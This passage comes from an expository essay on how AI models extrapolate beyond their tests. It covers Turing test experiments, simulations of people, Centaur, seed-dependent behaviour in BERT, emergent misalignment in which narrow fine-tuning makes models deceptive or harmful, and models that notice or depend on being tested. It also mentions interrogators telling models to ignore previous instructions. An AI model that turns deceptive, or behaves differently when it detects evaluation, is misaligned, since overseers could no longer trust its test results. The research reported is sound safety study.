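| LLaMa, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% | 247 |
| LLaMa, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | 123 |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | 141 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 133 |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | 125 |

GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt won 185 of its 254 games. If the interrogators had been guessing, it would have won about 127, and the total would rarely have differed from that by more than 16.

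Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if interrogators do not identify the human significantly more often than chance. This makes a small test easier to pass, because a real difference may go undetected. Prolific participants judged GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt to be the human in 32 of 76 games, which is not significantly below half, but the true rate could be as low as about 31 per cent. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that interrogators could detect a weak machine, and they did. The problem does not affect the result for GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt, because interrogators chose it as the human significantly more often than they chose the real person.

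However, the judges were not very demanding. Some picked ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, as the human and said that an AI would not be so rude. Judges identified the human in 77 per cent of games against ELIZA, only seven points above the 70 per cent maximum that Turing forecast.

GPT-4.5's win rate of 73 per cent is too high if the aim is to match a population. A machine that behaved like a randomly chosen participant would win about half its games against the others. An interrogator who knew these results could pick the less convincing witness and expect to be right in about 73 per cent of games. Jones and Bergen reply that people differ in how human they seem, so some real people would win most of their games too. This is a good reply if the machine only has to behave like some plausible person. GPT-4.5 did that, but it did not reproduce the range of people it played against.

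### What the persona prompt shows

The persona prompt described a character but did not specify its replies. When a stranger asked about its weekend, the model had to produce something an introverted young person might have done, in suitable slang and at a suitable length. The prompt worked because the model had already learned from text how to extend such a description to new questions. The same description would have made no difference to ELIZA, which only matches key words.

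The same GPT-4.5 model won 36 per cent of its games with the minimal prompt and 73 per cent with the other. An examiner who had tried only the minimal prompt would have underestimated what the model could do, so a failed test may reflect the instructions rather than a lack of ability.

The models still lacked an idea of what sort of person would convince a judge, and the researchers supplied one. They chose the persona after trying five prompts and seven models in earlier games. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human-like but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

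Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, the description of the game that human players received and asked it to write its own prompt. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. With that prompt, judges in Finland could not reliably tell the model from a person. A person no longer has to write a character for the model, but the experiments differ in too many ways to show that ChatGPT 5.2 is better than GPT-4.5 at choosing one.

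### Longer conversations and other judges

Five-minute games sample very little of what people do. The median game in the first two studies by Jones and Bergen contained eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. As with Shieber's random conversations, the results apply to conversations like those sampled, which in these studies were the ones untrained judges chose to have.

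Interrogators might have identified the machines more often if they had asked better questions. They were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or used a known trick such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. Few did this, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Interrogators who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were no more accurate than the rest.

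To find out whether judges needed more time, Jones and Bergen ran 396 fifteen-minute games with 205 new participants from Prolific. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 with the persona prompt. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of its games (89 of 150), LLaMa in 56 per cent (84 of 151) and ELIZA in 17 per cent. GPT-5's result was only marginally above chance. LLaMa had won 65 per cent of its five-minute games on Prolific, but the fall could be due to chance. So ordinary judges could not reliably identify either language model in fifteen minutes, though judges who make small talk for that long may not learn much more than they would in five.

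The Finnish games were longer still, at 30 to 100 minutes. Segersven and Henttonen had expected the model to fail, because models train on much less Finnish than English and colloquial Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. Of the 36 judges' final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Excluding the undecided judges, this result is compatible with a true accuracy between about 35 and 68 per cent. The games were also less searching than their length suggests, because judges asked only about five questions each and each participant was answering another player's questions at the same time.

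The judges gave reasons for their verdicts after each question. In the 58 cases where they relied mainly on language, such as a missing comma or a colloquial word, they made about 20 more wrong choices than right ones. They did somewhat better when they considered whether an answer revealed a personal history or feelings.

Judges who share an unusual experience may be harder to fool. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model got the facts and the slang right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Jones and Bergen suggest further experiments with hour-long games, interrogators who have expertise in AI or psychology, and practice with feedback.

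Speech also reveals much that typing hides, so people who could not identify a machine from its typed words might still recognise it by its voice. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that hold spoken conversations, and human judges classified dialogues correctly about 73 per cent of the time.

### Imitating one person

A judge who has never met the respondent can only decide whether some person might have written the replies. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, set the harder task of imitating a particular person to someone who knows them. The interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with the real person and an impersonator, and has to say which is which. They discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, so that the interrogator can't identify the real person by asking about things only that person would know.

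The researchers built a system to imitate Wellyanto himself. It drew on 434,085 messages from eleven years of his conversations, and he had sent about 39 per cent of them. It also had his personality test results, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. Before each reply, a program found the 50 stretches of old messages most similar to the current conversation and gave them and the other material to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

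In ten rounds between the system and one of Wellyanto's friends, both pretending to be him, interrogators picked the system as Wellyanto seven times. In twenty rounds between the system and Wellyanto himself, they picked him thirteen times. Neither result differs significantly from chance. The thirteen correct choices are compatible with a true accuracy of about 43 to 82 per cent, so his friends may or may not have been able to tell him from the system.

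Even a much larger study of this kind might show little, judging by the results with only human players. When three people who knew each other well played the game, interrogators identified the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds, again no better than chance. A ten-minute chat about an elephant apparently reveals little about who is typing. A machine could therefore succeed in this game and still give answers on other topics that the person it imitates never would.

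*Individual Turing Test* (2026) compared judges who knew the simulated person with judges who did not. Five strangers picked some simulations' replies at least as often as the real person's, but seven acquaintances picked the real person's most often. The groups are tiny, but this difference is what we would expect if the simulations produced sensible replies without duplicating the person.

### Simulating people from interviews

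Joon Sung Park and colleagues simulated more than 1,000 people by giving a language model the transcript of a two-hour interview with each person and having it answer questions as that person. One test used the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire about people's attitudes and circumstances. According to *The AI interviewer*, the simulations reproduced participants' answers nearly as reliably as the participants themselves did two weeks later.

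People change their minds, misread questions and guess, so the participants' own consistency serves here as a human ceiling. Park and colleagues divided each simulation's agreement with the person by the person's agreement with their own earlier answers, and reported an average of 85 per cent. For example, if someone repeats 80 per cent of her answers after two weeks and the simulation matches 68 per cent of her answers, it scores 68/80, or 85 per cent.

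Even a high score of this kind may depend heavily on what people have in common. Suppose that 80 per cent of people answer yes to each question in a survey. A program that always says yes will agree with 80 per cent of all the answers, but it cannot identify anybody who would say no. To find out how much a simulation has learned about an individual, we need to compare it with one given no information about that person, or check whether its answers vary from person to person as the real answers do.

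Wellyanto and colleagues report that Peng and colleagues later made both checks on similar simulations, in 19 studies of "digital twins" that a language model produced from more than 500 survey answers per person. Over 164 outcomes, the correlation between the twins' responses and the real people's was only 0.20, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The twins were only modestly better than a model that had no information about the individual.

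This makes the 85 per cent reported by Park and colleagues weaker evidence that their simulations captured what distinguishes one participant from another. It doesn't refute their result, because their simulations had interviews to work from and their score is on a different scale. It also suggests that someone trying to duplicate Aunt Bertha could collect 500 of her answers and still predict her new ones little better than he could predict a stranger's.

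The survey questions were new to the simulations but of a familiar kind. Park and colleagues also used personality tests, economic games and replications of experiments, which varied the task more. None of these required a simulation to hold a conversation in the person's place, so they don't show how well it would answer the visitor's unexpected questions.

### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a language model trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. The researchers made it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on a dataset called Psych-101. The dataset contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, all written out as text. Many of the experiments involve learning which of several options gives the highest reward, while others cover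 memory, planning or decisions under risk.

Centaur was trained on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested on the rest. Before each choice, it received the instructions and everything the participant had done so far, and assigned a probability to each possible response. Its score is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the response the participant made, so lower scores are better. A score of 0.44 means that the geometric mean of these probabilities is e^(−0.44), or about 64 per cent. The table compares Centaur with the original Llama and with models that psychologists designed for particular tasks.

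| What was new in the test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participants | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| The story around the task | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| The number of options | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| The subject, logical reasoning | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | none |

Centaur predicted new participants' behaviour better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them. This partly tests how well Centaur matches individuals, because it could use each person's earlier choices. But it had each person's choices from only one experiment, and the average score does not separate what it learned about the person from what it had already learned about people in general.

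Even the best possible predictor would score above 0, because people's choices are partly random. If someone picks the left-hand option 70 per cent of the time and nothing reveals when, even a predictor that knows this rate can do no better than about 0.61. Binz and colleagues supplement their scores with a noise-ceiling analysis, which estimates how much of people's behaviour any model could predict. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) instead uses a model of learning, with settings estimated from other people's choices, as the closest available stand-in for a human baseline. It does this for one experiment, the two-step task, in which people learn which of two first moves tends to lead to a reward. The learning model scored 0.59, compared with 0.51 for Centaur. Centaur's lower score is clearly better, but the comparison doesn't show how close Centaur came to the noise ceiling.

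The other rows of the table concern new situations, which vary in how new they are. For the change of story, the two-step task was about magic carpets, whereas Psych-101 had only versions about spaceships. The rewards worked in the same way, so Centaur had to generalise to new wording. For the change in the number of options, people chose from three. Psych-101 had no experiments with three options, but it had some with two and some with more than three, so this test is closer to interpolation than to extrapolation.

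Logical reasoning was further from Centaur's additional training, because the researchers had kept all such experiments out of Psych-101. Centaur still predicted people's answers better than Llama did, but it typically gave those answers a probability of only 19 per cent. How good that is depends on how many answers people could choose from, since guessing at random among five would average 20 per cent. Llama's original training data also probably included text about logic, so the subject was missing only from the additional training.

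### Letting Centaur make its own choices

Predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving like her for a whole experiment. Suppose a person chooses 100 times between two slot machines. The left one pays more often until halfway through, when the odds reverse without warning. She picks left 55 times, notices the change and picks right for the remaining 45. A program that always predicts she will repeat her last choice gets 98 of its 99 predictions right. But when the program plays by itself, it has to continue from its own last choice, like the steering machine that learns from recordings. If it starts on the left, it picks left all 100 times and never shows the adaptation the experiment was designed to reveal.

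Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a milder form of this fault in Centaur. They ran it 32 times on a task like the one with the slot machines, feeding its own choices back to it. Centaur adapted only weakly to the reversal, and in some runs it kept picking the machine that had stopped paying. The original Llama predicted choices less well than Centaur but adapted better when it played by itself. They compared the results on this task with those of a simple model of learning rather than those of human players, though people and animals are known to switch within a few trials of such a reversal.

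Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play by itself and reached a more favourable conclusion. In the horizon task, people choose between two options and know beforehand whether they have one free choice or six. They explore more when they have six, because what they learn can guide their later choices. Centaur averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. In the two-step task, its runs reproduced the mixture of strategies that different people use.

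Namazova and colleagues also tested Centaur on the horizon task, and found that it did not show the difference that people show between having one choice and having six. Its choices also did not improve over the six as people's do. Both results can be right, because two players can earn similar totals while making their good choices at different times. Centaur did well only on the average over the whole game, which is a looser criterion than the pattern of choices within it.

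A different criticism is that Centaur explains nothing. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because Centaur offers no mechanism and the same method could fit any data with enough regularity. This is a serious objection to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but it matters much less if the goal is only to imitate human behaviour. Namazova and colleagues agree that a simulator could be useful without explaining anything.

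Centaur was also tested on a task from outside its additional training, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. Players have to work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, using only feedback on whether each card was right. The rule then changes unexpectedly. People sometimes stick to the old rule for too long, or lose track of a rule they had already found. Centaur made many more mistakes of both kinds than people did. A specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur and behaved more like people when it played by itself, though it had the advantage of being designed for such a task.

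## What trained models do in cases their training and tests left open

Centaur's weaknesses appeared when researchers gave it tasks that its prediction scores did not cover. They examined only one trained model, so we cannot tell from their results whether a second model with the same training and scores would have had the same weaknesses. By the counting argument, the second model could behave quite differently, but real models might not.

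In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) further trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, on the same examples of one task. The model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The copies differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting values of the component that chooses among the three answers.

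On new examples from the same source, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. The copies also tended to make the same mistakes, since any two agreed on 93 per cent of the examples on average. The researchers then gave the copies a diagnostic test with sentences on which a common shortcut fails. The shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps like this, the worst copy got none right and the best got 66 per cent, when guessing would have got 50.

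This pattern fits the theory of learning from random examples, which guarantees good results only on new cases from the same source; the copies agreed on those cases but differed on others. McCoy and colleagues think many solutions fitted the training examples about equally well and BERT's inductive bias was too weak to favour one of them, so the solution each copy reached depended on chance. An engineer who had trained a single copy could not have told from its score on the standard test whether it used the shortcut.

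### Underspecification

The usual name for this problem, underspecification, comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

They distinguish this from a flaw in the data. In one earlier study, a program for diagnosing skin cancer relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks did predict cancer in the data, so any program that made the best use of the data would have relied on them, and retraining would have produced the same fault. With underspecification, the data allow both good and bad solutions, and retraining may produce either.

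D'Amour and colleagues trained models several times, changing only an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, the number that sets the random parts of training. They then compared the models on stress tests, which use unusual groups of cases, data from a different source or deliberately altered inputs. Models that scored equally on standard tests performed differently on the stress tests in every application the researchers tried, including medical images, language and health records.

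They recommend testing for each behaviour that matters and developing training methods that favour the right kind of solution. Such tests are useful, but they are also finite criteria.

### Later studies of repeated training

Later work found that the amount of variation depends on the model and the task. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) trained two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a small set of paraphrases. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but most of this came from the particular questions in the test. On an unlimited supply of similar questions, the estimated standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one, so larger models are not always more consistent.

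Models trained with different random seeds may behave more consistently when they learn from large amounts of general text. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that such models gave to the next piece of text. The models first became more alike and then diverged. Larger models became more alike again later in training, but smaller ones did not. The models also agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones, and more on grammatical words such as "the" than on words that carry most of the content.

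Two studies also give different impressions of how much the random seed matters. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on 34 points of grammar under 96 training conditions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was only 0.020, though in a tenth of cases it was 0.160 or more. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the seed moved scores on a 1,000-question test by about twice the usual sampling error of 3.4 points. A researcher who trained one model by each of two methods could easily mistake a difference of that size for an effect of the method.

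A model can also be consistent and still misunderstand what people wanted. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) asked models for up to 25 solutions to programming tasks with incomplete descriptions. The solutions varied nearly three times as much as when the descriptions were complete, but on many tasks they all followed a single interpretation, and the models often missed the intended one. Where the solutions agreed, checking for agreement would not have revealed that the description was incomplete.

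### Emergent misalignment

In these studies, the open cases were mostly unusual examples of the task the models had learned. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that narrow training could also change a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to the task. They called this emergent misalignment.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarises an experiment in which a model was trained on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, how far it respected human interests) and for coherence. Coherent answers that scored below 30 for alignment counted as misaligned.

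By this measure, 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6 per cent of answers to 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. As a control, they trained on the same flawed code but presented it as material for a computer security course. This largely removed the misalignment, so the code alone could not explain it.

The model's extrapolation is unwelcome, but people would find it easy to understand. Someone who discovered that a programmer had been hiding security flaws in customers' software would also distrust his advice about money or health, but would have no such reason to distrust a teacher who used the same code in a lesson.

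The control result has not held for every model. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller open model, between 1.8 and 5.2 per cent of answers were misaligned after training on the insecure code, compared with between 4.5 and 8.0 per cent after training on the educational version. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the original experiment.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They used 3,202 test items and excluded those on the same subject as the training data, because a model trained to give bad medical advice is not generalising when it gives more of it. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same questions with good answers, and these models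 barely changed.

The table gives the average shift in behaviour as a proportion of how much worse the behaviour could have become. If a model deceived people in 60 per cent of cases before training and 80 per cent afterwards, its shift would be 0.5.

| Model | Average of all behaviours | Deception | Change in ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
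| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

The two newest models, at the bottom of the table, changed least. Newer models might resist the effect, although Gemma-4-31B still became much more deceptive. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the training method may not have reached the parts that matter. Ministral's large shift may partly reflect a loss of ability, since a less capable model makes more false statements even if its aims haven't changed.

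Domingues and colleagues also asked all 104 trained models the eight original questions. The results were a good guide to how much a model's behaviour had changed overall, but a poor one to which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of models with identical rates of misaligned answers, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. Training on insecure code would have seemed harmless from the original questions alone, because the models gave no misaligned answers to them on average, yet their discrimination score rose by 0.18.

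Each of the 104 models was trained only once, so these results do not show how much a model's behaviour depends on the random seed. Language models judged the answers, and only one person checked a sample of their judgements.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

One explanation is that the model infers from its training examples what kind of author to imitate. Bad advice on one subject suggests a reckless or malicious author, who would give bad advice on other subjects too. This would resemble the persona prompts in the Turing test experiments, except that the model infers the character from examples. A rival explanation is that training makes many small changes to the model that help with the narrow task, and some of them happen to affect other behaviour.

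Nadaf tested these explanations on Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training. For each of four unrelated subjects, he gave the model the same text twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious, and recorded how its internal activity differed. The differences lay along similar directions across subjects, with an overlap of 0.513, compared with about 0.0008 expected for random directions. The model therefore already had something like a general representation of a reckless speaker.

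He then blocked those directions while training the model on harmful examples. With the block, 0.0 per cent of answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7 per cent without it. Blocking the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding activity along the reckless directions to the untrained model produced up to 45.4 per cent misaligned answers. Spreading a fixed number of bad examples over four subjects also caused more broad misalignment than the combined effects of training on each subject could explain.

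These results support the first explanation, because they show that the link between subjects existed before the narrow training. But blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that one can be prevented without the other. All the measurements come from one model. Domingues and colleagues point out that supporters of each explanation have used different models and data, which makes it hard to test the explanations against each other.

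Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found further signs that the original model influences the outcome. The model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could help predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. They also varied the training schedule, looking for one that taught the narrow task equally well without the broad harm, but found no strong example.

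The copies of BERT seemed to differ by chance in how they treated the open cases. In emergent misalignment, the narrow training examples also leave other subjects open, but something the model learned earlier seems to push its behaviour there in a particular direction. Its makers could repeat the training with a new seed and get much the same unwanted result.

### Inferring rules from examples

Another way to study extrapolation is to give a model a few examples of a rule and ask it to state the rule. *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) used rules that change strings of letters. Suppose the possible letters are a and b, and a model sees what happens to every string of one or two letters. Only "ba" changes, and it becomes "bb". One rule that fits is "change a to b if the letter before it in the input is b". Another is "change a to b if the letter before it in the output is b".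 They differ on "baa", which becomes "bba" under the first and "bbb" under the second.

Hua and colleagues told the models which type of rule to look for and how many letters it could depend on. With that information, the examples were enough to determine the rule for strings of any length. The models did not have to guess which assumptions to make, but they still had to find the rule.

In one of the harder settings, with four letters and three changes to discover, five of the six models never produced rules that fitted all the examples they had been given. The sixth, OpenAI's o3-mini, succeeded on one function in ten for two types of rule and three in ten for the third, though it found about two thirds of the individual changes. Giving models more examples tended to make their rules fit worse, even though the new examples were consistent with the old ones.

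These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. Sun and Saparov's *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) provides somewhat newer evidence, since a later version of the study includes OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Sun and Saparov described imaginary worlds with invented kinds of creature and asked models to explain some observations. If Amy, Sally and Polly all belong to one kind and are all cute, the simplest explanation is that every creature of that kind is cute. A model could also "explain" the observations by repeating that each of the three is cute. Both answers fit the observations, but only the first lets us predict whether another creature of that kind will be cute.

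In the simplest worlds, GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 nearly always gave explanations that fitted the observations. They found the simplest explanation noticeably less often, and this difference remained as the worlds grew more complex. Some of the weaker explanations were close to lists of the cases seen. The invented worlds prevent a model from relying on remembered facts, but they also remove the background knowledge that people use to judge which explanations are sensible.

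Many everyday problems have no single correct rule. For instance, if a player wins three matches and loses one, we can only estimate how strong she is. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a language model write thousands of such problems and programs that calculated the probability of each possible answer. On these problems, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was less accurate than Llama 3 8B, a much smaller and older model. This result assumes that the programs' answers are correct, even though a language model wrote the programs.

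The researchers then trained two small models to reproduce the calculated probabilities. The trained models did better on problems with patterns of evidence absent from their training. Those trained only on sports problems also improved on healthcare problems. Their estimates moved closer to human judgements too, which matters more here than agreement with the programs. Suitable examples can therefore teach a model to extrapolate in a way that works on another subject and that people are more likely to share.

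GPT-4.5's success with the persona prompt is similar evidence from conversation, since most judges accepted its extrapolations. These successes are consistent with emergent misalignment, because in both cases a model seems to infer a general character from limited information and apply it in new situations. Whether people accept the result depends on which character the model infers.

### Behaviour that depends on being tested

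All of these experiments assume that a model answers questions in a test as it would answer similar questions outside one. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks what an examiner can conclude if this might be false. In his model of the problem, a response can depend on both the conversation so far and a signal z, which is anything the system observes that is more common in tests than elsewhere. Unusually tidy questions could be such a signal, even if the system is never told that it is being tested.

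His theorem has three assumptions:

1. The examiner observes only a finite set of conversation histories.
2. The possible systems include some whose responses depend on z.
3. Two of the possible systems respond identically in all the histories the examiner can observe, but differently in some others.

The probability of a test record is the product of the probabilities of the examiner's questions and the system's responses. For the two systems in the third assumption, these probabilities are the same at every step, so both systems produce any given record with the same probability. The examiner therefore cannot distinguish them by test results alone, however many times she repeats the test.

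The proof is correct, but its conclusion that the test cannot distinguish two systems follows almost directly from the third assumption, which is that two such systems exist. The finite-query theorem already implied as much for systems that ignore z. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional and does not claim that behavioural tests are useless. They can still reveal faults and measure how well a system behaves in the conditions tested. The theorem does not establish how often training produces a system of the troublesome kind.

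He also trained a small language model whose behaviour depended on explicit signs that it was being tested. This shows that such a system can exist, but he created the dependence deliberately, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary training would produce such dependence.

A second result is more useful to an examiner because it limits how differently a system can behave inside and outside tests. Let I be the information, measured in nats, that the system's observations give about whether it is in a test, with tests and ordinary use equally likely beforehand. Let V be the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of responses in the two situations. Then:

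V ≤ √(2I)

For example, suppose a simulated robot always sees guardrails beside a dangerous path during tests, but sees them only half the time in ordinary use. If the guardrails are the only difference it can observe, they give it about 0.216 nats of information about whether it is being tested, and the formula limits V to about 0.66. The exact limit is 0.5, because the robot sees the same thing in tests and in half of ordinary use. If the guardrails were equally common in tests and ordinary use, the information I would be zero and the robot would have to behave the same way on average in both.

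This is another reason to judge samples of ordinary conversations, or at least to make tests resemble them. But an examiner may need to create rare or dangerous situations, because waiting for them to occur would take too long or cause harm.

There is also evidence that some models notice when they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported a measured rise in evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test. Noticing a test is not in itself bad behaviour, and the model may act exactly as it would have otherwise. But this awareness removes one reason to assume that good test results will carry over to ordinary use.

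### Evidence from inside a model

Inspecting a model's internals can provide evidence that its answers do not, as it did for the 100 copies of BERT. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that the copies' weights, the numbers adjusted in training, fall into two groups. Within a group, one can move gradually from one copy's weights to another's without passing through much worse models, but between groups one cannot. The groups were almost the same as those the diagnostic test had separated, with the copies that used the shortcut in one and the more successful copies in the other. The standard test had not revealed this division. The weights alone would not show which group used the shortcut, but testing a few copies from each could.

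In Nadaf's study, the trained models' answers did not show the expected difference between insecure code and the educational version. He could still detect a difference by calculating how the first step of training would change the probabilities of good and bad answers. The insecure version pushed the model further towards bad answers in 69 per cent of the 75 groups of questions. However, the difference was small, and ordinary harmless conversations pushed the model towards bad answers more strongly than insecure code did. The measurement is therefore informative only when it compares two versions of the same material.

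Researchers can also change a model's internal activity and see whether its behaviour changes as they expect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. The experimenters had identified a direction in the original model's activity that was associated with honesty. Strengthening it in the retrained model reduced the rate only to 24.2 or 20.8 per cent, depending on the method. The direction evidently still affected the model's behaviour after retraining.

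Findings about one model's internals may not apply to another. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compared small models that differed only in their random starting values. The models developed similar abilities to work out the meaning of ambiguous words, but the components most important for this were in different layers. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfect explanation of a model describes only one of many models that would have performed equally well.

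This is a serious problem for a general theory of how language models work. It is less serious for engineers who need to understand the particular model they intend to release, though they would have to inspect it again after retraining. They would also need evidence that an internal feature that accompanies good behaviour in the cases they studied will also accompany it in others. Santos-Grueiro considers this an open problem, because the feature might reflect a superficial habit or a response to test conditions.
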